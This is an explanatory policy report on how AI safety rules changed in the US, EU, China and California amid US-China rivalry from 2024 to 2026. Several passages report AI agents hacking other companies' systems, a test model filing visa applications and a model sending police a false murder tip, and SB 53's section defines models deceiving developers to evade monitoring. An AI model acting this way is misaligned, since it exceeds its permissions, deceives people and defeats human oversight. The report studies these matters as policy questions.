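# AI safety rules that tightened despite geopolitical competition since 2024

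## What does it mean for an AI safety rule to tighten or loosen?

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and official codes that governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Some apply to the companies that build the most powerful models and address disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Others cover everyday uses, such as software that sorts job applications or chatbots that act as companions to children. Nearly all the rules are recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California enacted the first US state law on the most powerful models in September 2025.

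Governments have written these rules while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI, and many people expect that competition to weaken the rules. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many such remarks and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind them, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, considers the belief false but thinks it has come to dominate AI policy. Some analysts do want lighter rules for the sake of the race. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that fines and compliance costs abroad drain American firms' resources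 and create an opening for China.

ITIF is advising governments on what they should do. Whether rivalry actually makes governments loosen their rules is a factual question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as loosening. A rule tightens when a legal change or official action adds a duty, makes more parties comply, raises a sanction or starts enforcement. It loosens when a government repeals, narrows, postpones or stops enforcing a safety duty.

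### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong version of the claim is that rivalry makes all governments loosen their AI safety rules. The weak version is that rivalry makes the rules less strict than they would otherwise be, which could be true even while the rules tighten.

A single competing government that adds binding duties would be a counterexample to the strong claim, and China appears to be one. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations in China. The most important, from 2023, requires companies to register generative models with the government and test them before public release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and a model has to answer at least 90 percent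 of them "correctly". The early rules are largely censorship rather than safety, which weakens them as evidence against the strong claim. But Sheehan adds that over the past two years the Chinese government has extended its rules to psychological harm to users and the labelling of AI-generated content.

The weak claim is much harder to test, because nobody can observe the rules a government would have written without a rival. Abiri points out that the final July 2023 text of the same Chinese regulation kept the security assessments but dropped the draft's blanket licensing, and cites scholars who link such leniency to the race. So one regulation can count against the strong claim and give some support to the weak one. Researchers have also made claims like the weak one outside AI. *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, Radaelli's survey of research on how countries compete through their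 rules, describes work at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne that identified policies where standards "would have been higher" without such competition.

Evidence on the weak claim therefore has to come from how governments reach their decisions. Evidence against it would include drafts that survived intact although opponents invoked China, drafts that lawmakers weakened for unrelated reasons such as cost, and governments under heavy competitive pressure writing rules as strict as those of governments under little. An official dropping a measure and naming the rival as the reason would support the claim. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. According to Sheehan, the version he signed two weeks later cut the period for voluntary government testing before a model's release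 from ninety days to thirty. Trump's stated reason may not be the real one, but evidence for the weak claim is rarely more direct.

### Why rivals might race to the bottom

The reasoning behind both claims is older than AI. In the usual story of a race to the bottom, as Radaelli tells it, one country lowers its standards to attract capital and skilled workers. Other countries lose business and lower theirs in response, until all of them are worse off than if they had agreed on common standards. In the AI version, countries compete for a technological lead.

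In this table, two governments, A and B, each choose strict or lax safety rules. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B are both strict, they compete on equal terms with safer AI, and each gets 3. If only A is lax, A pulls ahead and gets 4, while B falls behind and gets 0. If both are lax, neither gains a lead, both face the danger, and each gets 1. A does better by being lax whether B is strict (4 against 3) or lax (1 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both end up lax with 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

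The conclusion depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lax government facing a strict rival gets only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its lead is short-lived. A strict government facing a strict rival then has no reason to loosen. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which both governments can stay strict and get 3 each as long as each trusts the other to do the same. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

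In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely against a safe rival gets 2.4 points in a round, and the rival gets 0.6. Two unsafe players get 2 each, and two safe players get 1 each. Unsafe play is therefore the best choice whatever the other player does, and in a single round both players do better than if both had played safe. Only the risk of disaster, which builds up over the game, can make mutual unsafe play the worse outcome. Without that risk, the expected totals for two safe and two unsafe players are in a ratio of 59 to 68, so two safe players do better once the chance of losing everything through unsafe play exceeds about 13 percent. Two governments could thus agree about the race and still disagree about loosening a safety rule, because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

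Real governments may not behave like the ones in the table. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. They argue that a race requires firms that move across borders in response to regulation and governments that write their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". This is some reason to doubt the strong claim, but it does not settle the matter for AI, because a government that fears military inferiority might loosen its rules even if no company threatened to leave.

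### Five ways to tighten a rule

Counting laws, or pages of law, is a poor measure of strictness, since a single sentence can ban an entire activity. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) compares better methods. One is to count a government's policy instruments and assess how demanding they are, how many people or firms they reach, and whether the authorities have the capacity to apply them. For AI safety rules, it helps to split these criteria into five dimensions: coverage, duties, outside verification, sanctions and enforcement.

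Coverage is who has to comply. Radaelli and Rangoni give the example of an emission standard that applies only to plants above a certain size. If the government lowers that size threshold, more companies fall under the standard, so the rule has tightened even though the standard itself is the same. Duties are what the companies under the rule must do, such as test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing its risks or report accidents to the state. Outside verification is whether anyone other than the company checks that it has done these things. A duty to publish a safety plan becomes much heavier when an independent auditor has to confirm that the company follows the plan. Sanctions are the penalties for not complying, from a modest fine to an order that takes the company's product off the market.

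Enforcement is whether officials use the powers they have. It matters separately because a government can loosen a rule without changing its text. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when other countries cut their labour standards, a country tended to cut its own. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. If AI follows the same pattern, someone who reads only the statutes would miss most of the competitive loosening. A grace period, in which a law applies but the authorities impose no fines, is also a matter of enforcement.

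A single reform can tighten some requirements and loosen others. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, traced 19 EU environmental laws that national governments or the European Commission had openly marked for cuts, through 47 reforms. The 2006 reform of the bathing water rules removed 26 requirements and added 10. The waste shipment rules lost 4 requirements and gained 30 between 1984 and 2006. Overall, cuts were less common than either expansion or no change, even among the 29 reforms that followed open calls for cuts. Calls for deregulation are therefore weak evidence that it has happened. However, Gravey and Jordan did not count changes in enforcement capacity, so their method could not detect the less visible loosening that Davies and Vadlamannati found.

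### Statutes, codes, inquiries and pledges

Two measures with the same wording can differ greatly in legal force. Radaelli and Rangoni describe three criteria from the study of international law: how binding a text is (obligation), how little room it leaves for interpretation (precision), and how much authority a third party has to apply it and settle disputes (delegation).

A statute scores highest on obligation, although a vague statute that no agency supervises may change very little. US executive orders are weaker because they direct federal agencies and the next president can revoke them. A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it, but it can carry more weight when it is linked to binding law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their compulsory duties under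 the AI Act.

Opening an official inquiry is a step in enforcement and creates no new duties. The authority uses powers it already holds to demand documents or answers, and the inquiry sometimes ends in penalties. Company pledges have the least force because the company can withdraw them. Abiri notes that Google quietly dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons. A pledge gains force when a statute requires the company to publish it and keep to it.

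### Two baselines

Whether a rule has loosened also depends on the baseline. Gravey and Jordan measure each change against the status quo, which works well when a law takes effect soon after it passes. But large AI laws often take effect in stages over several years, so the status quo can mean either the duties in force at the start of 2024 or the duties that lawmakers had already scheduled to begin later.

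A hypothetical country has no AI rules in January 2024. That June, its parliament passes a law requiring makers of medical AI to have an outside auditor test their products from 1 August 2026. In May 2026, three months before the requirement takes effect, parliament begins to reconsider it.

| What parliament does in May 2026 | Compared with January 2024 | Compared with the schedule |
|---|---|---|
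| Leaves the law alone | Tighter from August 2026 | No change |
| Moves the start to 1 December 2027 | No change at first, tighter from December 2027 | Looser for sixteen months |
| Repeals the law | No change | Looser for good |

The postponement is a loosening by the second baseline, because patients lose sixteen months of audits that the law had required. It is not a loosening by the first baseline, because no audits took place in January 2024 either. Both descriptions are accurate, so people who use different baselines can disagree about whether a rule has loosened while agreeing on the facts. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, titled an essay *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*. That title fits the EU's AI Act only by the second baseline, because no duty under the Act was in force at the start of 2024.

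Under the first baseline, repealing a law that has not yet taken effect counts as no change, which seems wrong. A government that schedules ten duties and delivers six looks worse under the second baseline than one that scheduled none. The second is still more useful for the weak claim, because a schedule records what lawmakers intended before later pressures reached them. But it only roughly approximates a world without rivalry, since lawmakers may postpone a duty simply because the technical standards are not ready.

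### Compute as a legal threshold

Most rules for the most powerful models identify them by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". The US state laws on frontier models set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so the EU's coverage is wider on this measure.

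*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", less closely tied to risk than a model's abilities are, but relatively easy to measure. The paper supports using compute as a first filter to decide which models get a closer look, but advises against using it to decide whether a model is safe enough. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute is popular with lawmakers because it lets them identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

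A rule with a fixed training-compute threshold can tighten or loosen without being amended. As developers train with more compute, more models cross the threshold and the rule tightens. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, dangerous models can fall below the threshold, which loosens the rule.

### The main events, 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024, the main US federal measure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act that December. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that never became law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. In September, California enacted its frontier-model law, SB 53, and the US Federal Trade Commission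 opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. New York's frontier-model law followed in December. South Korea's act took effect in January 2026. In June, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing, and two days later *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported a new attempt in the House to override state AI laws. During 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, but in August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that would also override state laws. By October, Illinois had a frontier-model law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). After the November midterm elections, Smith expected the differing state laws to survive but thought a federal standard could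 follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

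## What did the US federal government loosen, and what did it later add?

The US federal government provides the strongest evidence that rivalry loosens AI safety rules. Within days of taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the main federal measure on AI safety and made American "dominance" in AI the official goal. His administration has since asked more of AI companies, especially after OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, but most of the new measures are voluntary.

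### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it required federal agencies to write reports, guidance and standards, but it also put duties on companies. Any company training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and about how it protected the model from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

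Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Wilful violations of the act carry a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The order gave the government no power to stop a release, whatever the tests showed, and did not require anyone outside the company to check the results. Companies began reporting in early 2024. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

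Biden's administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, a small office inside NIST, the government's standards agency. The institute could not demand access to models. It tested them under voluntary agreements, the first of which were with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

### Repeal in the name of dominance

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which put no duties on AI companies. Its stated policy is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

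In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," but the institute had never had the power to impose standards. CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. Because of international competition, it now also looks for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and tries to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

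The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. Its introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan recommended that agencies look for regulations to repeal and consider a state's AI rules when they award federal money. It also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, review Biden-era investigations in case they "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

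The plan also recommended safety measures to agencies, including research on how models work internally, government testing of the most powerful models and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. None of these recommendations were binding on developers.

This supports the weak claim, because the officials who loosened the rules repeatedly cited the race as their reason in official documents. They also had other reasons. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, partly because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The document that revoked the order also revoked dozens of other Biden measures and gave no reason specific to AI. A Republican president might well have revoked the order even if China had no AI industry.

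### What the repeal removed

The repeal ended the reporting duty, the only binding safety duty that the 2023 order had placed on AI developers in general. The immediate effect was small because few if any released models had crossed the 10^26 threshold by then. But the duty also covered planned models, so the government lost its right to be told about them just as developers were reaching that scale.

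Much of the rest survived in some form. The guidance that agencies wrote under the order was voluntary for companies, so its loss changed no one's legal obligations. In April 2025, a new memo replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. Voluntary testing continued under the new name, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes frontier developers as partners of CAISI.

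The repeal loosened federal policy relative to both the start of 2024, when the order was in force, and the stricter version of the reporting duty that the Commerce Department had been preparing. The loosening was limited because the United States had so few binding federal AI rules to remove.

### Voluntary testing returns

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening section he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration and again refers to "global AI dominance". The order nonetheless gives the government a new role in checking frontier models. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government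 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section that sets out this process cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The Trump administration's approach places weaker duties on companies than Biden's 2023 order did, but it may allow stronger outside verification. The 2023 order required companies to share their own test results with the government. Officials can now examine the model itself, but only if the company agrees.

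Trump shelved a draft of the order in May, citing the US lead over China. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) calls that draft "nearly identical" to the final order. The main substantive change was a shorter period of government access. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for only 14 days. Companies have their own reasons to want a quick release, so the cut may owe as much to their lobbying as to fear of China.

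The testing scheme is mostly secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting in August, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Her sources said it left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exclude the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

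Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the scheme because a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Thierer has a point about informal pressure, since a company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. But the order sets no penalty for refusing, so by the definition used here it adds no duty.

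### The September accord

By September 2026 the hacking incidents had put the administration under pressure to do more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September, five weeks before congressional elections.

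They signed a document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Each company promised to take four steps:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" over what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
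2. Have its own staff monitor the models, with enough authority to keep them from hacking into systems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. Create a committee of its board of directors to go through the findings of both the internal and the external reviewers.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball, and Congress was at an impasse.

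The Biden administration had obtained similar promises in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names seven companies that made them, including Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the 2026 accord. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the accord's signatories were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. The board committee and the regular external audit of internal controls are more specific than most earlier pledges. But the accord does not tighten any rule, because a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

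The administration presents the accord's voluntary nature as a strength. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that the companies have too much to lose from a disaster and will be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord "a start".

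Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" among developers will reduce the risks. His objection is hard to answer with promises alone, because the accord has no penalty to offset the advantage a company could gain over its rivals by skimping on safety.

Rivalry was again among Trump's reasons for not going further. On the day of the signing he promised never to stifle AI's growth and added, "we're leading by a lot". He said there was no "second place" in the race with China. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he said he had not wanted to cooperate much, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" Political donations are another possible explanation for his not going further. According to The Straits Times, people who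 run or invest in AI companies were among the top individual contributors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave it $25 million.

### Deadlines and a demand for incident reports

In early October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to oversee the accord and other AI policy. Its first public act sounded much more like regulation. Its leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". They were responding to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, and to a statement by police in Philadelphia that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip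 about a murder.

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, treat the demand as a break with the voluntary approach. They note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. Its statement also cited no statute. If the demand is legally binding, it is a broader tightening than the 2023 reporting duty because it applies to every AI company. Without a legal basis, it is a strongly worded request. In the same statement, the task force was unusually clear in rejecting the idea that the race excuses lower standards: "innovation will never be an excuse for compromising national security".

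The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. At the meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies set dates for the commitments in the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor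 model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The Federal Trade Commission investigates

The FTC's investigation has more legal force. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the accord. It covers the risks that technology from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies poses to consumers, according to CBS News in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

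On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and are enforceable in court. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. A source told Curi that the FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations and make top executives testify.

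The legal basis is the FTC's general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which long predates AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This power is an imperfect fit for AI safety because when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer system, the victim may never have been the developer's customer or have seen its advertising. A case about what a company told its own customers would be easier to bring, which may be why the FTC wants the marketing materials. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can seek an order that changes the company's conduct, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order.

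The FTC can also use this flexible power for purposes other than safety. In July 2026 it proposed to treat developers as likely deceiving users if they steer a chatbot's answers in ways users do not expect. The proposal is separate from the safety investigation but relies on the same power. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticises it as an attempt to control what chatbots say.

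The table compares the accord and the investigation with the duty that Trump repealed.

| | 2023 reporting duty | September 2026 accord | FTC investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies training or planning models above the compute thresholds | Six companies that chose to sign | Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies |
| Duties | Report training plans, security and test results | None in law | No new safety duties, but companies must answer the demands |
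| Outside verification | None | An external auditor, hired by the company | FTC staff examine internal documents |
| Sanctions | Small fines or up to a year in prison | None | Possible orders, with fines for breaking them |
| Enforcement | Reports from early 2024 to January 2025 | None | Demands sent in October 2026 |

The investigation counts as a tightening of enforcement, because officials have started using existing powers against the leading AI companies. It has not changed what those companies must do to make a model safe. It still counts somewhat against the strong claim, because the same administration had told the FTC a year earlier to avoid burdening AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the agency and helps lead the task force, has endorsed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems.

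The investigation could also make the accord partly enforceable. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. If a company falsely told its customers that independent auditors had checked its safety controls, the agency could bring a case on the same grounds.

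## What does California's SB 53 require, and how has it worked?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, follow those plans and report certain incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its requirements are binding, whereas the federal government relied mostly on voluntary commitments.

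SB 53 is a tightening by both baselines, because at the start of 2024 California had no frontier-model law in force or scheduled. But it is much weaker than a bill that Newsom vetoed a year earlier. It also did not require developers to tell the state when their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, incidents that the developers disclosed in the summer of 2026.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

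Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training a model. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An independent auditor would have checked developers' compliance, using standards set by a new state board.

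If a model killed or injured people, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would have been up to $20 million for the first offence and $60 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also have sued for damages or asked a court to stop the developer's conduct.

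Several, but not all, of the largest developers fought the bill fiercely, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). Eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening over a state bill, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that a state has no role in regulating AI's national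 security implications.

The committee's long extract from the veto message contains no reference to China or any other rival. The line about innovation could still support the weak claim, but a governor whose state is home to most of the leading AI companies has reason to protect them whether or not another country is catching up.

### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose an approach based more firmly on evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended the principle of "trust, but verify".

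*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes so quickly that acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because the companies have most of the technical knowledge, the state lets them design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies ways to check it. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later. Cuéllar helped write both reports, so the second is a sympathetic account of the design.

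The working group compared the AI industry to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI companies know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models, and a disclosure law makes it harder for them to withhold that knowledge.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to follow the working group's recommendations. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Senator Scott Wiener) presented the new duties as a way to write into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so that all large developers would compete on the same terms.

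### What SB 53 lost on the way

Lawmakers then narrowed the bill. The Assembly committee attributes the changes to "opposition concerns" and lists the opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two more technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

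| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Earlier drafts of SB 53 (2025) | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Large developers, with a revenue threshold of $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
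| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Who can update the coverage | A new state board | The attorney general | Only the legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeats | $10 million | $1 million |

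The loss of the audits matters most because, without them, verification depends mostly on whistleblowers, incident reports and penalties for false statements. According to an earlier version of the committee's analysis, lawmakers had added the audits to follow the working group's advice on outside assessment, and had set them to start in 2030 to give an AI auditing industry time to grow.

The amendments are evidence of how company lobbying can change a safety bill, but only indirect evidence about rivalry between countries, since companies have commercial reasons to resist audits and fines wherever their competitors are. The Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

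### Who has to comply

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have nearly all the demanding duties.

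Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

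### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

Each large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. Those internal risks include a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

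The law sets no standard for what the framework must promise. A company could meet the requirement to describe its use of outside assessors by saying that it seldom uses them. But a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so the promises it does make are enforceable. This gives the law some force against a company that abandons its safety commitments when a competitor pulls ahead. It also encourages companies to make few or vague promises, which are harder to violate.

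A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only include a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can put all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model.

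Developers may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers often use their strongest models internally for some time before release, and they don't have to publish a transparency report about a model they never release. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, but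 under the final law the summaries are confidential.

### Reporting an incident

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
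3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

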